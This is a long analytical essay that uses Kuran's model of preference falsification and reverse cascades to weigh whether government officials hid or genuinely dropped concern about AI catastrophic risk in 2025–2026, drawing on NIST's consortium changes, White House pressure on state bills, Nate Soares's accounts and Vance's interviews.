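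The order in which people fall silent is no better as evidence. Nine officials might ignore each other and watch only the first. When she drops the subject, all nine decide to drop it too, but some have a speech due next week and others have nothing scheduled for months. The record would show one silence after another, just as in a chain. To tell the two apart, one would have to find an official who kept speaking when a chain would predict silence, and then look at what later officials did. In the second row of the table, if the official with a threshold of 40 had kept speaking, those with higher thresholds would have too. If later officials fall silent even though several of their peers have not, they are probably reacting to something else.

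Slee is more critical, arguing that one can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising, because beforehand a nation of people hiding their views looks just like a contented one. He adds that the concept makes it dangerously easy to read one's own opinions into other people's silence. One of his examples is Kuran's claim that Americans hid their objections to affirmative action for fear of censure, which Slee thinks many would consider exaggerated, at the least.

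Slee overstates the first point. The communist governments' confidential surveys did record discontent before the marches of 1989, so a researcher with access to them could have told the two nations apart. But his warning applies fully where no such surveys exist, as with ministers and AI. People will find it natural to believe that officials privately agree with them, whether that means secretly fearing AI or being relieved to drop fears they thought silly.

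Good access doesn't guarantee a good guess either. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA studied the country and concluded that it was an island of stability. Khomeini's case is more useful because we know what he said in private. He said publicly that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to contain the unrest. We know that his speeches exaggerated his confidence only because those associates repeated what he told them.

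### Asking people afterwards

Officials may not accurately report what they used to think, even once it is safe to speak. Kuran expects people to misreport their past views once a revolution has succeeded. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car in the Soviet Union*, a blog post that summarises Kuran's 1991 article, adds that such claims help the movement grow. Latecomers pose as long-standing members of the opposition, which makes it look older and larger and encourages more people to switch.

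In a cascade into silence, an official who had sincerely signed a warning in 2023 might say in 2025 that he had only been humouring the alarmists. If concern later came back into fashion, he might say that he had meant it all along. Sunstein's acquaintances who disowned diversity programmes in 2025 could have been telling the truth or adjusting to the times. Sunstein also quotes a former Nazi on ordinary people's views under Hitler: "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?" The man said that what people claimed to oppose depended on where, when and to whom they spoke, and that even then one had to guess why they said it.

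Some of the misreporting is innocent. Kuran argues that historians find revolutions inevitable because people project onto the past trends that only later events revealed. After a revolution, so many conflicts come into the open that almost any writer with a little imagination can fit them to almost any social theory. Similarly, once a few officials have admitted to hidden worries, a researcher looking back on 2025 could mistake any dull speech about opportunity for suppressed fear.

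What people say in public can also change what they privately think. According to Living Economics, a website that draws on Kuran's work, people who consider a thought too disreputable to voice may eventually stop thinking it. When everyone praises something, they hear only its advantages and become less aware of its disadvantages. An official could therefore hide a fear in the spring of 2025, stop hearing anyone mention it, and no longer feel it by the following winter. If asked then, she could truthfully say that she wasn't worried, even though she had been in the spring.

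Records from the time are free of these distortions of memory, though the people who wrote them may still have wanted to impress a reader. Researchers can also use each record's date to compare it with the penalties in force that month.

### Where governments fit the model badly

Kuran could ignore each person's effect on the outcome because he was describing large numbers of citizens, whereas few officials make AI policy. One adviser in a small meeting can change a paragraph of a declaration or save an institute's budget, which gives a frightened official a reason to speak that a demonstrator doesn't have. That influence can also give her a reason to keep quiet. If she expects to lose her post for mentioning loss of control, she may drop the subject in public so that she can keep working on it. She would be hiding her view to protect the policy rather than her reputation, and she might do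 it even if all her colleagues were still speaking freely.

Officials also speak for an office. A deputy minister at a summit usually reads a text that her department has agreed, and her audience knows it. Reading it may do little harm to her self-respect even when she disagrees, which in the model means a low c and a low threshold. Falsification would then be easy and common, but also less informative, because nobody took the speech for a statement of her own views. Slee complains that cascade models focus on individuals who respond to each other and marginalise organisations. This is a serious fault when the models are applied to governments, because when a cabinet adopts a new line, a hundred officials may change their wording on the same day because someone told them to.

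An election can also replace officials who worried about AI with others who never did, and the public record will look as if worried officials had gone quiet. Replacement can even start a real cascade among those who remain. In the first row of the table, suppose a newcomer who never mentions AI risk replaces one official with a threshold of 20. Two people are now silent, which is enough to silence the other official with a threshold of 20, and the cascade continues until nine are silent. A researcher who interviewed only those who had kept their jobs would find eight worried people who had stopped speaking, and might miss the appointment that started the cascade.

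Citizens in Kuran's model have no comfortable middle position. He assumes that a person who supports neither side gets no reputational reward, because parties deal harshly with free-thinking members. AI officials did have a middle position, "AI security". They could stop mentioning loss of control, still warn about biological weapons, and keep the approval of a government that disliked the word "safety". Whether the model should count such an official as silent depends on which danger she had been worried about.

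Slee argues that a regime can ignore a small protest but may have to crush a large one, and that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. His doubt about safety in numbers also applies to a reverse cascade, which assumes that speaking becomes more dangerous as others fall silent. That assumption sounds right for a diplomat who would be the only one at the table to raise the risk of catastrophe. But a minister may tolerate gloomy memos from one adviser but not from a whole department. In that office, the penalty for speaking falls as people drop out, so the last few can speak freely and the cascade stops early.

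A cascade among officials is still possible, but the ten-person example only shows what could happen and gives no estimate of how likely it was.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in what they imply outside official speeches. Private conversations are the most direct evidence but the hardest to get. Budgets and staffing are easier to find, but they lag, since money approved in 2024 may pay for work in 2025. A worried official may also lack the power to protect a programme. In 2026, concern about safety returned in Washington, and it became possible to check what people did when speaking up was less risky. Even then, an official who had feigned concern in 2023 might do so again if it won approval.

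| Explanation | Private talk in 2025 | Budgets and work | Order of moves | Who speaks when the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse cascade: officials hide a concern, and each silence prompts the next | They still voice worry to people they trust | Quiet work may survive while visible programmes shrink | The least worried stop first, and others wait until enough peers have stopped | Few at first, then many in quick succession, led by the most worried |
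| Hidden concern with a common cause: each official reacts to the same outside penalty | They still voice worry to people they trust | Quiet work may survive while visible programmes shrink | Moves follow the penalty and each official's exposure to it, whatever peers do | Each speaks as her own penalty lifts, without waiting for others |
| Changed minds: officials stop worrying | Private remarks match the speeches | Funding and staff move to other goals | Moves follow new evidence or experience with AI products | Almost nobody, unless new evidence of danger appears |
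| Feigned concern: officials were never worried | Doubts about the danger go back to 2023 or 2024 | Commitments were thin from the start | Officials stop as soon as approval for safety talk weakens, even before any penalty | Nobody, unless voicing concern brings rewards again |
| Replacement: new officials take over | Newcomers are unworried, and those who left still worry | Priorities change with new leaders | Moves follow elections and appointments | Former officials, who may never have stopped |
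| Relabelling: officials keep the concern and change the word | They discuss the same dangers in private and in public | Testing and research continue under a new name | Names change first, with little change in tasks | The same people, who may take up the old word again |

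## The case that officials hid a concern they still held

By the end of 2025, an American official who feared advanced AI had good reasons to keep quiet about it. The government had removed "AI safety" from its agreements with outside scientists. The chairman of a Senate committee had investigated a non-profit group over safety standards it supported, and the president's adviser on AI had dismissed people who warned of catastrophe as a "doomer industrial complex". Yet at least one elected official had told dinner companions in private that he worried about AI wiping out humanity. If speaking out had become risky and some officials were still worried, then at least some of the official silence in 2025 hid real concern.

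There is good evidence that officials stood to lose by voicing concern about AI safety in 2025, but the evidence that they were still worried is much weaker, and most of it comes from campaigners who want politicians to be worried.

### The instruction to outside scientists

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, housed the American AI Safety Institute and ran a consortium of outside partners. NIST says the consortium originally had more than 280 member organisations. In March 2025 the agency gave scientists in these organisations a new agreement. The magazine WIRED reported on it in a story that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

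NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows the wording of Trump's January order. It also dropped work on tools to trace where content came from and label synthetic content, and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

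The partners had reason to comply. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting staff across the government, and dozens of people at NIST had already lost their jobs. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a non-profit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She said she wasn't surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". WIRED could not establish whether anyone in the White House had been involved. But Whitford (2025) found in April, in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, that the president's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

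One researcher at a partner organisation criticised the new agreement to WIRED but asked the magazine to withhold their name for fear of reprisal. This is close to hiding a preference in Kuran's sense. But the researcher wasn't a government official, and the danger they described in most detail was that algorithms would discriminate against people by income or other demographics. They didn't mention engineered pathogens or loss of control.

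The agreement is mostly evidence of what the administration wanted. A NIST employee who sent it out was following an instruction and would have done so whatever she thought of AI. Whoever chose the wording had more freedom, but may well have believed in it. Evidence that officials chose to be silent would have to come from what they could write or say without a superior's approval, such as private correspondence or remarks at a workshop. If a scientist had stopped mentioning loss of control there too, while still raising it with close colleagues, it would be reasonable to suspect that she was hiding her concern. WIRED reported no example of this, and was unsure whether the new wording would much affect most researchers' work.

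The phrase "AI safety" may also have been more politically risky than talk of the dangers themselves. After Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advised Europeans working with Washington to present their efforts as action on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy rather than as AI safety initiatives. So a think tank that studies transatlantic politics considered "catastrophic risk" the less provocative term. If the think tank was right, officials in 2025 had more reason to hide a worry about discriminatory software than a fear of AI-designed pathogens.

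### Attacks on people who gave warnings

The non-profit that Senator Cruz accused in April 2025 was the Future of Privacy Forum. Cruz objected to its support for an early version of the Texas AI act, which would have required companies to get approval for AI systems before anyone used them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he demanded answers about its federal grants and called the group "woke". He also objected to its membership in the AI Safety Institute's consortium at NIST. The other members could therefore see that a powerful senator might hold their membership against them too.

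Cruz also described how the group had changed its public statements. In February 2024 it had announced grants to advance the White House's executive order on AI. After Trump revoked that order and told agencies to end grants related to equity, the group changed the announcement's title so that the grants would advance "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI". It later stopped supporting a network of state legislators working on AI bills, saying it wanted to avoid misperceptions about its mission. Cruz wondered whether Trump's order had prompted this decision too.

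If Cruz's account is right, the group rewrote its public record because of political pressure, and the two titles can be compared to see the change. But by his chronology the pressure came from the president's orders, and he doesn't suggest that the group was copying others. The references it removed were to equity. Cruz complained in passing that the group wanted to prevent "catastrophic events", but he was referring to its support for laws on bias and discrimination.

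Cruz had begun making such complaints before Trump took office. In late 2024, he asked the Justice Department for information about foreign attempts to influence American AI policy, in a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The announcement accused the Biden administration of imposing AI restrictions that enabled censorship. This timing helps the case for hidden concern, because officials could have foreseen before the Paris summit that talking about AI safety might become a liability.

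Members of the administration were openly contemptuous. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* collects some of their remarks. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of the "doomer industrial complex" and of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", by which he meant that companies were spreading fear to get rules that suited them. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* described two groups that promote AI safety laws, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, as having staff and money with ties to the left. A Republican who worked with either group now risked being linked to the Democrats.

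The change in commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's public statements is weak evidence that he learned to hide a concern about AI safety. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he strongly praised NIST and its AI work, according to Fortune (2025). In June, when his department renamed the AI Safety Institute, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He made both statements in public, and the first was to senators who were about to vote on his appointment. He could also have admired NIST's scientists while disliking regulation.

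These remarks probably discouraged people who worked or wanted to work for Sacks, Kratsios and Lutnick from voicing concern about AI safety. They are less likely to have silenced a minister in Tokyo or a Democratic member of Congress, who might have welcomed the dispute.

### White House calls to Republican legislators

The best-documented pressure on elected officials came in early 2026. Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House and a former Google salesperson, had introduced a bill that would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who reported safety concerns. A House committee passed it unanimously, according to The Next Web (2026). On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which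 published the leaked letter's contents, quoted a source who said that officials had urged Fiefia several times to drop the bill without offering any change that would satisfy them. The bill was dead by early March, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

Similar calls followed to Tennessee and Nebraska, where Republicans had introduced bills that resembled California's law on frontier models. Ken Yager, a Tennessee senator, said on 7 April that the White House had phoned that morning and that he had amended his bill at its suggestion. According to Axios' *Scoop* (9 April 2026), he assured colleagues that the bill no longer regulated companies merely for being frontier developers, "only chatbots". The Nebraska bill was narrowed in the same way. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* finds that in these cases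 the administration blocked safety requirements like California's but let states go ahead with rules on companion chatbots that protect children.

A White House official told Axios that the administration was eager to work with partners on a national framework, and another source said that the bills had come up in broader talks about the president's priorities. But Yager probably didn't learn anything new about frontier AI in one phone call, and Republican voters weren't demanding that he retreat. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) cites a Vanderbilt University poll in which more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI. Yager changed his bill because the White House asked him to, a much clearer case of pressure than anything in the federal record of 2025.

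However, the legislators didn't hide their views. Yager announced where the amendment had come from. Fiefia said after the letter that transparency, accountability and "clear guardrails" had to be the foundation of responsible AI policy. In early March fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object to officials pressing their colleagues to abandon bills on "risks at leading AI labs". But one Republican legislator evidently felt exposed, and complained to Axios about "unelected bureaucrats" only anonymously.

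In Missouri, a bill from Senator Joe Nicola would have made an AI system's owner or operator responsible for harm the system caused. Two fellow Republicans stalled it because they feared the federal government would withhold money for rural broadband. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, put the sum at almost $90 million, while MultiState put it at $900 million. Nicola phoned the White House to defend the bill and began work on its eleventh version. He told Mitchell that hearing of such threats "makes me want to push back even harder".

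The legislators gave up provisions they wanted but kept saying that they wanted them. In Kuran's terms, their public preferences stayed close to their private ones even though the policy changed. An outsider who judged their beliefs by the final text of the Tennessee or Nebraska bill would have been wrong. This supports the case for hidden concern, because all mention of a danger can disappear from official documents while their drafters still fear it. But it also means that a politician under direct pressure from the White House could still speak freely, at least in a state capital.

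The calls also came too late to explain why federal officials and foreign governments had changed their language a year earlier. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills of all kinds in 2025 and enacted 145, according to The Next Web.

### What politicians told Nate Soares

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop companies from building AI that is smarter than people. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A few months earlier, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he described a dinner with an elected official. Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest of them suggested only that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared recursive self-improvement,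 in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and a superintelligence that would wipe humanity "completely off the map". He thought this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also asked prominent people to endorse the book. Most elected officials declined to comment. He writes that some members of Congress praised it in private, but none of them had been willing to endorse it publicly.

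If both stories are accurate, some American politicians took the possibility of extinction seriously but spoke about it more carefully in public. Soares is a campaigner with a book to promote, and he chose which conversations to report. He acknowledges that he can't share all the details of such dinners. He repeats the dinner story in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* and adds that various officials in Washington agree with him, but this isn't independent confirmation because he is again the source.

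Officials also face social pressure at a dinner with campaigners. Politicians like to please their company, and a guest who fears the end of the world will probably be pleased to hear that an elected official fears it too. Soares says people have raised a version of this objection with him, that such officials are merely telling supporters what they want to hear. The official may have exaggerated his fears at the dinner, just as he may have played them down elsewhere.

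The dinner could also have taken place in 2024, before Trump's return made the subject more awkward, since Soares places it among anecdotes he had been collecting for "the last year or so". He doesn't name the official, so nobody can check what the man said in public before or after. The official may have been giving the same warning in committee hearings.

The private praise for the book is even weaker evidence. A member of Congress can find a book serious and well argued without believing its title. Endorsing it publicly would also have associated her with its demand to halt the race to superintelligence, which goes far beyond concern about safety. And if she had never spoken publicly about AI before 2025, her silence that year was not a retreat, because any fear she was hiding then, she would have been hiding in 2023 as well.

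People who had left government were more willing to endorse the book. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, both endorsed it publicly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical about extinction but favoured "prudent steps" against the worst cases. One would expect this if speaking out were risky for serving officials. But former officials talk more freely about most subjects, and these endorsements do not show whether their successors shared their fears.

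Some serving politicians spoke openly about superintelligence in 2025. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It book website, quotes American politicians of both parties from that summer. One called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another refused to vote for the ten-year ban on state AI laws because it would mean "the development of skynet", the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Campaigners selected these quotations too, but the statements are public and anyone can check them. They make it harder to argue that fear of punishment kept the rest of Congress quiet, although a Republican in a safe seat and a deputy secretary at the Commerce Department would not have faced the same punishment.

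### Vance on whether America could pause

Vance is the most senior official whose words may reveal a gap between his public position and his private concern. In the spring of 2025 he read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone. On 21 May the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat released an interview with him, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), which covers AI along with immigration and trade.

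MIRI's essay quotes the exchange that interested people who worry about AI. Douthat asked whether the American government would be capable of "taking a pause" if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance called it a good question and said he didn't know, partly because of the arms race. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI run by the People's Republic of China.

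Vance also said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership", at least not fully, on the changes AI would bring, and that he thought the Church was, according to Catholic World Report. Three months earlier, in Paris, he had told other governments to concentrate on opportunity. A reader who compared only the tone of the two statements might conclude that Vance had read something alarming after Paris and become secretly worried.

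Vance said all this on the record, though, to a newspaper with millions of readers, and no report suggests that it harmed him. Soares says that some of his friends took the answer as a bad sign, because Vance seemed set on racing China whatever the danger, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the question. Both interpretations are consistent with Vance taking the possibility of loss of control seriously without hiding his concern.

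Vance's answer in May is also consistent with his Paris speech. In Paris he ranked safety below other goals, and in May he gave a reason for doing so. A politician who thinks that AI could escape human control, but that a Chinese lead would be worse, can sincerely tell other governments to stop dwelling on safety.

More than a year later, Vance again expressed unease about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he told a Christian podcaster he finds something "really, really weird" around some AI practices. Axios describes this as hesitancy about treating AI as a person and about certain uses of it. It would be a stretch to read his remarks as a confession that he had feared a catastrophe in 2025.

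For now, the claim that officials were still privately concerned depends heavily on Soares. The leaked letter about the Utah bill shows pressure, but not what its writers or recipient privately thought of the risks. Biderman and the anonymous researcher worked with the American institute from outside. A better witness would be a former employee of one of the AI institutes who could describe what colleagues said after meetings.

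### Campaigners who censor themselves

At Soares's dinner, it was the other guests who held back. He complains that many people who understand the dangers of AI, especially in Washington, are too cowardly to describe them. In his experience, friends who fear extinction talk to politicians about chatbot-aided bioterrorism instead because it sounds more respectable.

Soares gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He knew some of the drafters and urged them to say plainly that AI threatened humanity with extinction. They did not take his advice, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares thought that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because people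 who expected AI to kill everyone would not ask for annual reports. After seeing who had endorsed the book, the drafter admitted to rethinking what people in Washington could accept, but still wasn't sure that blunter language would have worked in 2023.

The director of a French think tank on AI risk gave a similar account in 2026. About ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for international red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that senior officials who disagreed about one danger would stop reading. The director argued for naming the risks, then declined to sign and sent a separate submission that named them. The director said that nearly all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely in private are vague about it in public, and admitted that the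 French think tank had been too. It once removed the page about risks from its website.

This is stronger evidence of a gap between private and public views than the dinner story, because the director admits something embarrassing and explains why it happened. But the director also campaigns for blunter warnings, so has a reason to emphasise how common the problem is. The people involved are also advocates, who mainly feared that officials would ignore them. Some of this caution predates the retreat of 2025. The drafters of SB 1047 avoided talk of extinction while governments were signing declarations about catastrophic harm.

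Campaigners' caution could still affect officials. Suppose a diplomat privately fears that people will lose control of AI, but the dozen experts she meets in a year talk to her about deepfakes and cyberattacks. She may reasonably conclude that her fear is eccentric and leave it out of her speeches, even if nobody in Washington has threatened her. But the director doubts that many such diplomats exist, believing that most AI summit organisers have never had a conversation about extinction.

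## The case that officials meant what they said

On 11 July 2024 JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, told a U.S. Senate committee hearing that he had a number of worries about AI, such as chatbots making it easier for predators to reach children online. But he also feared that this legitimate concern was encouraging rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have", according to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 118-732*. He said the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation, and he suspected that the resulting rules would help those companies more than consumers. Seven months later he made much the same argument to foreign governments in Paris.

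If Vance already believed this in 2024, his Paris speech can be explained without assuming he hid any fear. The same could be true of many other officials. Voters may have replaced people who worried about AI with people who didn't, or officials may have stopped worrying because they learned something new. Some may have exaggerated their worries in 2023 and stopped pretending in 2025, and others may never have heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

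### New officials with old opinions

Vance did have a reason to please Trump in July 2024. Axios (2024), which reported his scepticism on the day of the hearing, called him a leading contender for the vice-presidential nomination, and Trump chose him four days later. But GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* (2024) notes that Vance had also praised Lina Khan, a competition regulator under Biden who supported AI regulation. Praising her was unlikely to win Trump's favour, which suggests that Vance's suspicion of large companies was sincere. The same article adds that he had described the companies' talk of existential risk as a lobbying tactic.

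Trump had committed himself even earlier. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed his AI order, he promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party repeated the promise to cancel the order in its July 2024 platform. It called the order "dangerous" but mentioned no danger from AI itself. In place of the order, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

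The phrase "human flourishing" then appeared in Trump's order of January 2025 and in the agreement that NIST gave outside scientists in March. Their drafters were using language that the party had published months before. When Trump replaced Biden's policy, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) described him as fulfilling his promise. He had made that promise in public while Biden was president and the White House was still promoting AI safety.

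Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, has an even longer record. In 2020 he was the government's chief technology officer and led its AI policy. A law firm's summary of that policy, *White House Issues Guidance for AI Regulation and "Non-Regulation"* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020), lists "light-touch" regulation among his goals. That February he criticised a European Union paper on regulating AI, which *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe’s AI Principles Clumsy* (Boyd, 2020) compares with the American principles. In September 2025 he told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI (Axios, 2025). He repeated this at the Delhi summit five months later, according to *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (AFP, 2026).

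Kratsios had therefore been hostile to regulation, especially by foreigners, for at least five years. In that time, the White House changed how it talked about fairness. Reuters' *White House proposes regulatory principles to govern AI use* reported that the first Trump administration told agencies to consider fairness, non-discrimination, safety and security. By 2025 Kratsios was grouping social equity with existential risk and climate "catastrophism" as ideological fixations, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He may have put up with the earlier wording, changed his mind about it, or used harsher language to suit the new White House. But none of these statements shows that he feared a catastrophe and then stopped talking about it.

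David Sacks, who attacked the "doomer industrial complex", came to the White House from venture capital, so he had no earlier government record to compare with his later statements. In March 2026 he endorsed a 2024 video in which the investor Marc Andreessen accused Biden's administration of trying to centralise control of AI, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a campaign group that sympathised with the charge. This is poor evidence of what Sacks thought in 2024, because by 2026 he risked nothing by agreeing with Andreessen.

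Trump's own remarks are harder to explain. In February 2024 he told an interviewer that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and that there was no real solution, according to The Hill's *Trump*. Later that year he told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI's capabilities were "alarming", and the two discussed how a faked video could start a nuclear war, TIME reported. In January 2025 he signed an order on AI that mentioned no such danger.

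Trump probably wasn't hiding a fear of AI when he signed that order. He had once called AI frightening, but he had promised to cancel Biden's order before he gave either interview, so he evidently saw no contradiction between fearing AI and opposing that way of regulating it. The examples he gave mostly involved faked videos, which he could worry about without supporting Biden's testing rules. He did have supporters to please, including Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who endorsed him in July 2024. Horowitz said that the two had discussed their AI proposals with Trump at a dinner, according to Fortune (2024). They might have disliked a president who talked about the dangers of AI, but they seem unlikely to have frightened him into silence.

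Governments changed hands outside the United States too. Of the seven national leaders who endorsed the G7's code of conduct in 2023, only Emmanuel Macron of France and Giorgia Meloni of Italy were still in office when the G7 met in Canada in June 2025. The other five were not at that summit, so they could not have retreated there. Some of their successors came from the same party and presumably kept many of the same advisers, but comparing the G7's positions in 2023 and 2025 still mostly means comparing different people.

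Turnover can't explain why officials who stayed changed their position, however. The change of American president did not replace Macron or the civil servants who draft summit texts in Ottawa, Tokyo or Brussels. Kraus argues that Trump alone can't account for the retreat, because France had begun to resist European rules in late 2023. Narendra Modi's government accepted the warning at Bletchley and then produced the Delhi declaration, which left it out. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter rules, finds that European policymakers who had proudly promoted digital regulation came to see it as a liability. It attributes this to elections that moved Europe to the right, to Trump and to growing concern with security.

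Changes of leadership explain the shift in American policy well, and perhaps much of the shift in the G7's, but they don't show what permanent officials thought. A civil servant who stayed may have followed a new minister's instructions without changing her own opinion.

### Competition, growth and two quiet years

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 came close to the best American models, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, had record stock market losses, and an influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

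An official could reasonably have concluded from this that, if Chinese companies were that close behind, a rule that delayed American models by six months might end the United States' lead. She might have thought such a delay worthwhile in 2023, when the lead looked larger, and sincerely changed her mind after R1.

But American politicians were already making the argument about China. In July 2024 Vance was claiming that light regulation would help America compete with China (Wright, 2024, *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist*). That month Andreessen warned against hampering American companies while China raced ahead. In the autumn a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that could surpass people at every task. The AI Now Institute interprets an October 2024 speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser,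 as saying that the government should help frontier companies stay ahead of China.

Trump also signed his new AI order four days before Nvidia's shares fell. R1 may have hardened opinion in Washington, but it can't have created a policy that Trump had been promising for more than a year. It could have mattered more to governments elsewhere. By Kraus's figures, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for everyone else. R1 made it seem possible for a country to catch up without matching American spending. A minister who had thought of AI mainly as a foreign technology that her country should help to regulate now had a reason to consider building it at home.

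Even a sincere argument from competition is about the disadvantages of caution and doesn't show that AI is safe. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, which gave governments less control over who used it and could have increased their fear of misuse. Concern about China also led to different policies. Biden's administration restricted exports of advanced chips, while Vance favoured open models whose inner workings anyone could copy. Wright points out that Chinese developers were among those copying them.

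An official can rank a danger below losing to China without hiding her concern about it, as Vance did in his answer to Douthat about pausing AI. She will give fewer speeches about pathogens, but she would give a friend the same ranking in private.

Officials also pointed to growth. In Paris, Vance promised higher productivity and better-paid jobs, and businesses had reasons to agree. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and Anthropic was reportedly earning over $333 million a month. Governments and companies planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI projects. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and said AI was already helping small firms sell more and hire more people. The Chamber lobbies for business and was likely to welcome a speech against regulation, but a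 minister in a slow-growing economy might find the growth argument attractive without being lobbied.

The armed forces had their own evidence of AI's value. Kraus gives the example of an AI-assisted Ukrainian drone attack in June 2025 that used equipment worth less than $250,000. Ukraine claimed it did $7 billion of damage to Russian aircraft. A defence official who had seen AI as a speculative danger in 2023 might have come to see it as a weapon her country couldn't do without.

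Public opinion moved in the same direction, though slowly. In Ipsos polls that Kraus cites, the share of people who expected AI products to do more good than harm rose between 2022 and 2024 by about 10 percentage points in France and Germany and by 4 in the United States. Changes of that size over two years could make politicians more comfortable with optimism, but they can't explain why official language changed so abruptly in early 2025.

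By 2025, the disasters that people had feared in 2023 had not occurred, even though companies had ignored the open letter's call for a pause and released many stronger models. An official could have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. This is probably the most common way to lose a fear, and officials would not have needed to announce that they had lost theirs.

Two years without a catastrophe would be a plausible reason to think the warnings were wrong, but neither Vance in Paris nor Trump in his January order gave that reason. It would also have been weak evidence, since the Bletchley signatories had warned about what the most capable models could do and had given no date. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because of concern that its models might help people make biological weapons, and impostors used AI-generated media in attempts to deceive American officials.

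The White House's Action Plan of July 2025 also counts against the claim that officials had stopped worrying. It included tests for biological and chemical weapons, which shows that some of Trump's advisers still took severe risks seriously after R1 and the boom in investment, and that they were free to say so in a White House document.

DeepSeek released R1 on the day the American government became hostile to talk of AI safety, so an official abroad who dropped the subject in February 2025 could have been reacting to DeepSeek, Trump, or both. It would help to find people who had turned against safety rules before Trump could punish anyone.

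In August 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor about SB 1047, the bill on safety reports, and said they were very concerned about its effect on the state's "innovation economy". Their party held the White House and a Republican victory was uncertain, so fear of Trump can't explain the letter. But the AI Now Institute sees it as politicians following the lead of the technology companies, which were lobbying hard against the bill. The Democrats were also objecting to one state bill, and may never have supported anything like it. Their letter shows that politicians could oppose safety rules without pressure from Trump, but not that they had changed their minds.

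### Whether the concern of 2023 was real

Many of the people who attacked AI safety in 2025 had never believed in it. They thought large companies had persuaded Democrats to fear the wrong thing. Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri made this case at the same July 2024 hearing as Vance. He said mail fraud is illegal whether the criminal writes the letter with AI or a pen, so Congress should look for gaps in existing law before creating a new system. He argued that only the largest companies could afford to obey sweeping rules, and he believed they supported such rules for that reason. He saw an "unholy alliance" between Biden's administration and big technology companies to shut out competitors.

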